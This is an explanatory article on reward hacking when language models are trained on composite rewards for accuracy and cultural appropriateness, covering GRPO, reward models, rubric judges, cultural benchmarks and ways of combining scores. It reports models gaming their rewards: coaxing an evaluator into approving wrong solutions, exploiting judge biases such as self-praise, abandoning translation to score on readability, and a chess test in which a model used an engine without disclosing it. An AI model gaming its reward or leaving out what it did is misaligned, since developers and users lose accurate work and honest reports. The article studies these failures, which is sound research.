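# Reward hacking when language models are rewarded for accuracy and for soft criteria such as cultural appropriateness

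## What is being rewarded, and what counts as hacking the reward?

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system's score keeps rising during training while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, are vulnerable to it whenever part of their score depends on judgement. Developers want assistants to be accurate, but also tactful, complete and culturally appropriate, and these softer qualities have no answer key. Developers therefore score them using a stand-in, usually another model's verdict, and training can raise that score without improving the quality itself.

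Suppose someone leaving a job in Germany receives a gift from colleagues at the farewell gathering and asks an assistant what to do with it. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question of this kind. One recommends opening the gift in front of the group, which is the German custom according to the norm behind the test. The other recommends thanking everyone warmly and opening it later, in private. Both are fluent and polite, but general-purpose scoring models gave the second answer the higher score even though it gets the custom wrong.

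A developer who wants better answers here would reward both correct facts (such as the firm's rules on the value of gifts) and fit with local norms. A single training score that combines the two is called a composite reward. If the measure of fit responds mainly to politeness, training will make the model more polite, but its advice about the gift can stay wrong.

### How training follows a score

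A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model then answers the next batch of prompts. The scores are the only information about the developer's wishes that this process uses.

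*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version of this procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An earlier method trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. If the answers to one prompt earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

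Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Tokens in an answer with a positive advantage become more probable, tokens in an answer with a negative one less probable, and a cap limits how far a single update can go. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

Suppose four answers to the farewell question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, the standard deviation about 0.14, and the advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Had the scores been 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the advantages would have been exactly the same. A hair's breadth in the scoring can thus steer training as strongly as a large difference in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and adds that leaving the division out has a cost of its own, since questions on which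 nearly every answer failed then count for less. Where all answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, however many of them were wrong. For a composite reward that simply adds its parts, it follows that once every answer in a group has the facts right, the accuracy score cancels out and the soft score alone decides what training reinforces. (Other ways of combining the scores behave differently.)

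Most versions also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The developer then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the trained model have drifted from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting; in *DeepSeekMath* it was 0.04. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the reason for the charge: a scoring model that learned from the starting model's answers is reliable mainly on answers like those. The penalty also slows learning, and some recent training recipes drop it where a fixed rule checks the answers. With softer scores they regard that as an invitation to reward hacking.

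### Where the score comes from

A proxy reward is a score that training raises in place of the quality the developer wants. The simplest is a rule that returns 1 if the final answer matches a key and 0 if it doesn't, often with a small extra reward for giving the answer in a format the rule can parse.

For qualities without a key, developers commonly train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. Its training data are comparisons: people, or a stronger model, mark which of two answers is better. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

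P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a₁) − r(a₀)))

A gap of 1 between two answers' scores means that annotators would pick the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training fits the scores to the annotators' recorded choices. Only the gaps are meaningful, so a score of 3.2 can't be interpreted on its own. A reward model therefore predicts which answer its annotators would have preferred, not whether the answer is true or the custom real. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these models, which produce a number, from generative ones, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict.

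A judge works in the generative way. It is a language model with a prompt that asks it to score answers, sometimes with a reference answer to hand and sometimes with a rubric, a list of written criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where s(cₖ, x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. A rubric for the farewell might give most weight to advising that the gift be opened in company and a little to a friendly tone. Such lists have practical value. In medicine and science Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, obtained relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, over training on a judge's single overall rating. But a rubric is still a text that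 a model has to interpret, and people from one culture may not agree on what belongs in it.

Answer keys do not make a score exact either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based checkers that reject correct mathematical answers because they are expressed differently, for example in other units. These rejections are false negatives, while rewards for incorrect answers are false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that what counts as a false positive depends on the designer's intention. If the aim was sound reasoning, rewarding a right number reached through faulty steps is a false positive. False positives are arguably more dangerous in training because they reinforce bad behavior, which the policy can repeat if the checker errs the same way every time, whereas false negatives withhold reinforcement from good behavior. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) cites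 evidence that checkers err systematically, and that the pattern of errors, more than their overall rate, determines whether training merely stalls or collapses. Accuracy is still the better grounded part of a composite reward, because one can usually establish whether a number is right.

### From a definition to a curve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) the average true reward, i.e., what the designer really wants. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

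J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change that increases it decreases the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, since it never ranks two plans in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe because it prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the other two rooms, by 2 to 1. Leaving something out of a proxy may therefore do no harm, but it is hard to tell in advance. More generally, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, as language models do when they sample, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy the same way.

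Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable, so the term poorly describes what happened in a particular training run. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained a small model against it in eight settings. Hacking appeared in six. In the other two, the bonus was available but the policy did not find it during the run.

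Definitions of hacking as an event need a threshold. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, typically the model before this stage of training. They count it as hacking when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes cases where a designer rewards the opposite of what they want, and the threshold excludes results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's. Wang and colleagues instead define hacking by the direction of change. They write a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and hacking occurs while average bias is rising and average true quality is flat or falling.

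The two definitions give different results for a training run that gains ten points of real quality and then loses five while its score keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion doesn't count this as hacking, because the model is still better than when it started, but the other definition counts the later stretch, when quality falls. The direction of change is the more useful test for deciding when to stop training, because it reveals the loss while an earlier, better version of the model is still available.

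Runs of that shape are common, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to chart them carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. Its choices between pairs of answers served to train smaller proxy reward models, and the researchers then optimized against the proxies. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. At first both scores rose. Then the large "gold" model's score peaked and fell as optimization against the proxy went on. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

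R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much real improvement each step away from the starting point brings at first, and β reflects how quickly that improvement fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A formula chosen on data up to n = 1,000 predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold standard was itself a model, so strictly the curve describes how one model's score diverges from another's.

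*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later examined the role of data by repeating the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. To benefit from twice the divergence, a developer therefore needs roughly the square of the number of comparisons, e.g., a million instead of a thousand. Gold scores also rise and then fall when the reward comes from a rubric. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a test outside the training data peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

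### Telling hacking from its lookalikes

The typical evidence of reward hacking is a proxy reward that rises while a reference score, a more trusted measure not used in training, falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gives a clear example from mathematics. A model was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Its accuracy improved for a while, then fell sharply as its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the evaluator to answer "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer on as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Since this changed only the reward, it indicates that the reward was the cause.

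Unstable training can look like reward hacking. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), one training run collapsed because many of its samples shared a long opening, and using one sample per trajectory fixed the problem. The paper reports reward hacking through self-praise as a separate problem. Runs can also collapse by chance. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) counts a run as collapsed when its reasoning becomes very short and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. One run met these criteria when only the initialization was changed, although the same reward had not led to collapse before. When the proxy reward and the reference score fall together, instability is a more likely explanation than reward hacking.

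The two can also occur in sequence. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's training score was about 0.50 by step 1,000, but its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. About 300 steps later, its outputs exceeded the length limit and training collapsed. The team doubled the limit and training collapsed again, so they concluded that the shape of the reward was at fault. Ruling out the length limit does not quite prove this, but the drop in accuracy before the collapse also supports it.

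A fall in the reference score may even result from how it is measured. Yuan and colleagues found that one model lost 1.3 points on a cultural test after training with an added reward for grounding answers in the relevant norm, and they traced most of the loss to answers in an invalid format. A failure may also have existed before training, so *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each trained model with its own starting point before attributing the failure to the reward.

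A genuine trade-off differs from reward hacking. If a developer gives more weight to local norms and the assistant covers etiquette at the expense of the firm's gift rules, accuracy drops, but the developer gets better etiquette in return. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a measured example of a trade-off from a small controlled experiment, in which raising the KL penalty to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The policy stayed closer to its starting behaviour, as the penalty requires, and did not exploit the reward. Recognizing a trade-off requires a separate reference score for each criterion. If independent raters find the etiquette better and the facts worse, the two goals compete. If the judge's etiquette score rises but the raters see no improvement, the policy is gaming the judge.

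Hacking is hardest to identify when people disagree about the goal, because there is no agreed standard to judge it against. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, reran a test in which OpenAI's model Astra had access to a chess engine and was told that the test measured "your ability" at chess. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. When Hoang replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", Astra used it in 1 of 10. Hoang infers that much of the apparent cheating was a permissible reading of a vague instruction, though this explains less well why Astra didn't mention the engine in its final reports. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that users have no protection in practice if they must find the one safe wording by trial and error. The experiment tested a finished model, not one in training, but the same ambiguity affects any score for cultural fit. If some Germans would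 open the gift at once and others would wait, an assistant that pleases one group of raters and displeases the other has not hacked the reward, because the developer has yet to decide whose custom the reward should represent.

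## How is cultural appropriateness turned into a number?

Someone has to write down which of the two farewell answers is right before anyone can score them, and every later step depends on that decision. To build their reward model, CRISP-RM, Yuan and colleagues collected written norms, created scenarios based on them, had a judge rate answers to the scenarios, turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse answers, and trained a model on the pairs.

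### From a norm to a scenario

The norms come from three existing datasets: 734 from CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge; 725 from NormAd, a collection of social rules; and 177 from FORK, a set of questions about food customs. NormAd already contains written rules. The other two contain questions with the correct answer marked, and a DeepSeek language model rewrote each correct answer as a one-sentence norm. Removing duplicates reduced the total from 1,636 to 1,629.

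A model can recite a cultural norm without recognizing when it applies, so Yuan and colleagues wanted scenarios that never mention the norm. For each norm, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted up to three settings that differ in time, place and the relationship between the people. It then wrote a story for each setting, ending with a practical question such as what to do with a gift.

Further copies of GPT-5.5 checked each draft. One copy, which did not see the norm, answered the question and named the custom it thought was relevant. A second copy, which saw the norm, gave five yes-or-no verdicts: whether the proposed action was appropriate, whether the story held enough evidence, whether the inferred custom matched the norm, whether the reasoning supported the action, and whether the text revealed the norm. If a draft failed on any of the five, the system rewrote the question or requested a new answer,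 and it discarded drafts that still failed after five rounds. This produced 4,430 questions covering 19 cultures. The final split has 3,521 questions for training, 449 for validation and 222 for a test called NormCompass. The test uses only norms from NormAd, because no language model had extracted those from a quiz question.

The filter keeps a question only if GPT-5.5 can work out the norm from the clues. After filtering, 1,619 norms still had at least one question, although such a filter might be expected to remove the customs that language models know least about, arguably the ones where a cultural reward would help most. However, the model that rewrote failed drafts could see the norm and could add clues until the custom could be guessed, so the scenarios for obscure customs may be easier than real situations.

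### From a rating to a reward

Ten language models answered every question, and further prompts produced answers of deliberately varied quality. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, saw the norm and rated each answer on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends the inappropriate action or would clearly make things worse |
| 2 | Mostly inappropriate, but with a concrete step that reduces the harm |
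| 3 | Mixed, or too vague to tell |
| 4 | Right action with a small practical defect |
| 5 | Right action and nothing that conflicts with it |

The judge is instructed to ignore writing quality, length and confidence. Advice to check local customs earns no credit unless it leads to a suitable action. The gracious answer that postpones opening the gift should score near the bottom of this scale.

The ratings are ordinal, i.e., a 5 is better than a 4, but the step between them need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Yuan and colleagues therefore used them only to form pairs. They took two answers to the same question with different ratings, labelled the better one y⁺ and the worse one y⁻, left out ties, and kept at most eight pairs per question. The reward model is a small Qwen3 language model, with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters, and an added layer that outputs a single number r. Training minimizes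 the Bradley–Terry loss

L = −(1/|B|) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where x is the scenario with its question, B is a batch of pairs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley–Terry probability introduced earlier. If the model scores both answers equally, the pair adds 0.69 to the sum. If it scores the better answer two points higher, the pair adds only 0.13, and if it scores it two points lower, 2.13. Training therefore corrects wrong rankings forcefully and hardly touches those that are already right by a wide margin. The size of the difference in ratings plays no part. A 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 5 against a 4.

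The finished reward model receives the name of the culture, the scenario, the question and the answer, but not the norm, so its knowledge of German gift etiquette, for example, has to come from its parameters. Its raw scores have no fixed range. To turn them into the reward that a policy is trained to increase, Yuan and colleagues subtract the median score of 2,566 validation answers (−2.08), divide by a measure of the scores' spread (6.89) and apply the sigmoid function σ. A median answer then scores 0.50, and the middle half of the validation answers score between 0.31 and 0.64.

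To test CRISP-RM, the researchers had it pick the best of 16 answers to each question. On NormCompass, the larger version's picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The judge that rated these picks had also supplied the training labels, which favours CRISP-RM. But CRISP-RM also scored highest on CultureForest, which uses a different scoring model, with 60.2 compared with 56.9 for random picks. All seven general-purpose models did worse than random on that test. CRISP-RM's advantage therefore doesn't come only from being trained and tested with the same judge, although some of the same researchers created CultureForest.

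### What annotator agreement measures

Two people also rated 100 of the answers, with the norm in front of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.700 between the two people and 0.732 between people and the judge. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if the ratings were shuffled among the answers. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. At 0.700, the two people disagreed 30% as much as shuffled ratings would. With only 100 answers, the judge's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it rates better than a person.

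These figures show that the scale is usable, because different readers apply the same norm to the same text in much the same way. They don't show that the norm is correct, since two raters given the same false rule can agree perfectly. They also don't show what Germans would think of the answers, because Yuan and colleagues do not report whether the annotators belonged to the cultures they were rating.

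Alpha also depends on which answers the raters see. If the sample mixes blunders with good advice, Dₑ is large, and the same amount of disagreement gives a higher alpha than it would if the answers were nearly equal in quality. Late in training, a policy's answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and GRPO amplifies small differences between them. An alpha measured on a varied sample is therefore weak evidence of whether the judge is reliable at that stage.

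### Picking a winner or grading on a scale

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, CARB, uses multiple-choice questions instead of rating scales. It tests reward models on 8,576 questions in ten languages and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety (mainly responses to toxic language) and linguistic matters such as idioms. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. For knowledge and values, the team produced the right answer by giving a strong language model reference material on the relevant culture. They produced the wrong ones by giving models material from another culture, such as American or Mexican customs for a question about China. A high score therefore means that a reward model can tell one culture's customs from another's, but not that it can tell an acceptable answer from an excellent one.

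The leading models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, scored as follows (percent correct):

| Reward model | Output | All cultures | German | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | written verdict | 76.5 | 83.4 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | written verdict | 75.9 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | written verdict | 74.7 | 84.5 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | written verdict | 74.5 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
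| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | number | 73.0 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (tenth) | number | 71.0 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 77.5 |

Seven of the top ten reward models write out an assessment before choosing. Safety was the easiest domain, with most scores around 80%, and values was the hardest, with large differences between cultures. A reward model's CARB score also predicts fairly well how a policy trained against it performs on other cultural tests.

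The exception is English, where models that output a number did better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to linguistic questions whose four answers are nearly alike. In one example, a person declines a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. The right answer ends "I'd love to join another time", and a wrong one ends "maybe I can join next time". Models that write out a verdict gave these two replies almost equal scores, which the team regards as a failure to detect a fine distinction. It is at least as plausible that both are acceptable and the answer key is too strict.

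Human checks on CARB were weaker than its size suggests. Three students judged 200 questions per culture, using the source documents and translations back into languages they knew. They agreed on 72% of the right answers and 81% of the wrong ones. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared with CRISP's alpha.

In a third design, people from the places concerned graded the answers. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, measured how closely answers resemble those of a native speaker in 47 language varieties. They divided this into fluency, tone, localized tone (fit with regional manners and expressions) and localized factuality. One prompt is about how to politely ask for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers adapted English templates to each place, and at least three annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The dataset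 has 6,423 pairs of answers and 81,014 ratings, with an average alpha of 0.84.

Before reaching that agreement, Whitehouse and colleagues ran a pilot on localized tone in five languages they spoke, and struggled to agree with each other. They then revised the prompts, replaced abstract ideas in the guidelines with concrete signs to look for, and screened out unreliable annotators. The share of paired ratings that differed by at most one point rose from 75% to 84% across those languages, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Clearer guidelines raise alpha by removing confusion about what a rating means, but they can also raise it by removing real differences of taste, because annotators learn to apply the guideline instead of their own sense of what sounds right.

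### Whose norms are they?

Reliability is how consistently a score comes out, and validity is whether it measures what it is supposed to. The validity of a cultural score depends first on the source of the norm. CARB's questions on everyday knowledge draw on two English-language collections, including an online reference called the Cultural Atlas. The right answer to one Chinese question about etiquette comes from a statement in the Atlas that tipping in China is derogatory because superiors do it to inferiors. The statement may well be accurate, but it is a description of Chinese people in English and is not based on a survey of them.

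CARB's questions about values do start from people's answers to the World Values Survey. One asks a model to play a Japanese person and state, from 1 to 10, how far it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The item's survey data cover 1,353 people in Japan but give a single value, 8, so the right answer expresses strong agreement. In the three wrong answers, the speaker complains about screens, lost traditions or loneliness, and two of these answers give a 1. Some Japanese people surely hold such views, and an assistant playing one of them would not be making a cultural error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores on values to how hard it is to judge something so subjective. Part of the difficulty may come from reducing a population's range of opinions to one number and marking everything far from it as wrong.

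Labels also hide differences between cultures. CARB's ten "cultures" are languages that cover fourteen national cultures. "Arabic" combines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan, and "Spanish" combines Spain and Mexico. CRISP's published statistics count Hong Kong under China, Zulu norms under South Africa and African American norms under the United States. Yuan and colleagues kept the finer labels in the data, so the reward model can still use them, but the totals do not show how many norms each smaller group has. They also warn that their norms are references for a context and should not be used to make assumptions about individuals.

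MENLO treats European and Mexican Spanish as separate varieties, and its results suggest that the distinction matters. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small judge on their data, its accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 15 points for European Spanish and rose by nearly 3 for Mexican Spanish. This evidence is weak because the test set has fewer than 40 pairs per variety on average, so a change of 15 points amounts to about six pairs.

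### Does the number survive a change of wording?

If a score measures a stable property, trivial changes to the question should not change the score. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this for the surveys that researchers use to decide which culture a model resembles. They asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A researcher could therefore place the same model closer to a different country just by reordering the options.

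Indirect questions did not give steadier results. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job application letters rewritten to sound, for example, individualist or collectivist. Preferences shifted when the model had to explain its choice first, and some also shifted when it played a career coach instead of a hiring manager. In another experiment, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It appeared to value some nationalities more than others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale.

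When the researchers grouped 65 countries by only one or two of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance, in both the human data and the models' answers. A score for gift-giving and table manners is therefore weak evidence of attitudes to hierarchy. The researchers also tested prompts that told models to answer as people from a given country. With a simple prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. An optimized prompt reduced this to about twice as far.

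These experiments tested what models say about values, not how reward models score answers. A judge given a written norm has less room to vary its judgments than a model asked for an opinion. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that cultural tests are invalid in principle, and they recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance and look for ways their own results could fail.

However, a judge's grades depend on how the answers are presented. Whitehouse and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 detailed criteria and had it grade answers either one at a time or in pairs. They then checked whether its grades put the two answers in the same order as the human ratings, counting ties. With the same answers and criteria, accuracy was 42% for separate grading and 59% for paired grading. Detailed criteria helped separate grading more than paired grading, presumably because a judge that sees two answers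 can already compare them. A developer who reports a cultural score should therefore also report the exact prompt.

### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose 60 of 100 Germans would open the farewell gift at once and 40 would wait. Each person rates three answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | The 60 rate it | The 40 rate it | Mean | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open it in front of everyone | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 5 |
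| Open it later, in private | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Thank everyone and do what feels comfortable | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

Averaging the ratings gives the top score to the noncommittal answer, which nobody considers the best. Taking the majority rating gives it to the custom of the 60, as if all Germans shared it. Bradley–Terry training on individual choices also ranks the majority's custom first, since 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. The same opinions can therefore reward a bland answer or a stereotype, depending on how they are combined. This is an argument from arithmetic, not an experimental finding, but both rules are used in practice. MENLO takes a majority vote for its ratings in general, and averages them for judge training and testing where no expert rating exists. CRISP's scale discourages blandness by giving a vague answer at most 3, but this ties the reward to whichever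 custom is on the list.

Some evidence is consistent with each half of the argument but doesn't prove it. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the answers that models gave for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every value scale, while the real countries differed much more. The models' answers were bland in this sense, but the study didn't examine how ratings were merged during their training.

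The closest evidence for the stereotype comes from a training run. Whitehouse and colleagues used a judge trained on their ratings to reward a small policy for fluency, tone and localized tone. They left out localized factuality because their judges were poor at rating it. Across ten languages, a second judge's average rating rose by 0.86 points, while human raters' average rose by 0.36. Since people also rated the answers higher, the judge exaggerated the gain, but this was not reward hacking in the sense of falling quality. The team suspects that automated judges favor a "stylistic caricature" of native speech but did not test that explanation.

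One alternative is to score each group separately. Yuan and colleagues cite Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, a 2026 method by Minsik Oh and others that balances a reward model's preferences across subcommunities within a culture. Separate scores would let an assistant tell the departing employee that most colleagues will expect the gift to be opened and that some won't mind waiting. The developer would still have to decide which communities get their own score and how to weight the scores when combining them into a single reward.

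## How are the scores combined, and which answers does the formula favour?

Training needs one number for each answer, so a developer who scores accuracy and appropriateness separately has to combine the two scores. The rule for combining them, called aggregation, determines how much compensation the reward allows, meaning how far points on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

Suppose the departing employee asks two things at once: whether the firm's rules allow them to keep the gift, and how to receive it. Accuracy, a, is 1 if the answer states the rule correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A judge scores appropriateness, s, from 0 to 1. The policy produces four answers:

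| Answer | Accuracy a | Appropriateness s |
|---|---|---|
| A: right about the rule, but blunt | 1 | 0.2 |
| B: wrong about the rule, but gracious | 0 | 0.9 |
| C: right and fairly tactful | 1 | 0.7 |
| D: wrong and curt | 0 | 0.1 |

C is the best. Most developers would also want A to score higher than B, since wrong advice about gift rules can get the employee into trouble even if it is kindly phrased.

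### Adding the scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

r = a + w · s

where w is the weight of appropriateness. A earns 1 + 0.2w and B earns 0.9w, so B overtakes A once 0.7w exceeds 1, that is, once w exceeds about 1.43. Above w = 5, B even overtakes C. As long as w stays below 1, no wrong answer can outscore a right one, because the soft score can add at most w. With several soft criteria it is the sum of their weights that has to stay below 1, which long rubrics easily violate.

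*IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on mathematics in English, Hindi and Marathi with a reward that adds several scores together. A correct final answer earns 2 points. Similarity to the reference solution earns up to 2.5 in the easiest stage of training, correct step numbering earns 1, and faulty numbering can lose 0.5. Any integer as the final answer, even a wrong one, earns another 0.5. A wrong integer after well-numbered steps with a similarity of 0.9 therefore gets 3.75 points, while a correct integer after steps with a similarity of 0.5 and faulty numbering gets 3.25. The weight on similarity shrinks to zero by the hardest stage, where a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. The trained models did become more accurate, so a formula that lets other points make up for a wrong answer doesn't always lead models to sacrifice accuracy for those points.

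In one translation experiment, adding an accuracy score to a softer score favoured answers that weren't translations. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into Japanese. The reward was an equally weighted sum of accuracy, as measured by the learned metric BLEURT, and readability, as measured by a formula for Japanese text. One Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it paraphrased the sentence in English, which earned 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Over the whole test set, its readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge that played no part in training preferred its translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. With a different starting model, Sarashina, accuracy also fell, but the judge preferred the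 trained version 66% of the time, so a drop in one score doesn't always mean a worse translation.

Equal weights failed here because they don't give equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues show that, for very large groups, the correlation between one reward and the GRPO advantage is

(σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ · σₖ)

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group, σ that of the total, and Xₖ the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to σₖ/σ. A reward that varies three times as much as its partner then has a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage, and the partner has 0.32. Readability varied more than accuracy throughout the training run they plotted. A developer who sets w without knowing how widely the judge's scores spread has therefore not really decided how much appropriateness counts.

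### Multiplying, or letting soft points through a gate

If the reward is the product r = a · s, A gets 0.2, C gets 0.7, and both wrong answers get 0. B cannot overtake A, however high its soft score is or however the two scores are weighted.

OpenAI used a product in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, wanted to replace training that rewarded a model for either complying or refusing. One of their test prompts asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, which could come from a fireworks technician or from someone building a bomb. The earlier model o3 answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to fire-safety standards and offered other help. For prompts of this kind the reward is

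r = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and somewhere in between for borderline cases. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked or if it offers useful alternatives, so a good refusal can also score well.

When the scores are multiplied, a high score can't make up for a zero, but it can still make up for a low score: an answer with a safety of 0.6 and a helpfulness of 0.9 earns 0.54, more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5. Models also grade both safety and helpfulness, whereas accuracy in the farewell example is checked against an answer key. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new training made answers safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. It also made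 the model more helpful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues didn't compare it with training on a sum of the same two scores, so the result doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared adding and multiplying the scores for correct answers and correct format on science questions. With GRPO, the product did better than the sum on one model (an overall score of 44.4 against 41.4), clearly worse on the second (54.3 against 63.2) and slightly worse on the third (67.6 against 68.7). The second model's gap came almost entirely from GPQA, a set of very hard questions, where the sum raised correct formatting from 37% to 77% but the product left it at 38%. This is probably because a product gives no reward for good formatting when the answer is wrong, so a model that is usually wrong gets few chances to learn the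 format.

A product also punishes the right but clumsy answer. If the judge gives A an appropriateness score of 0, A earns no more than B, and the correct fact counts for nothing. A gate avoids this by counting soft points only when the answer is right:

r = a + w · s if a = 1, and r = 0 if a = 0

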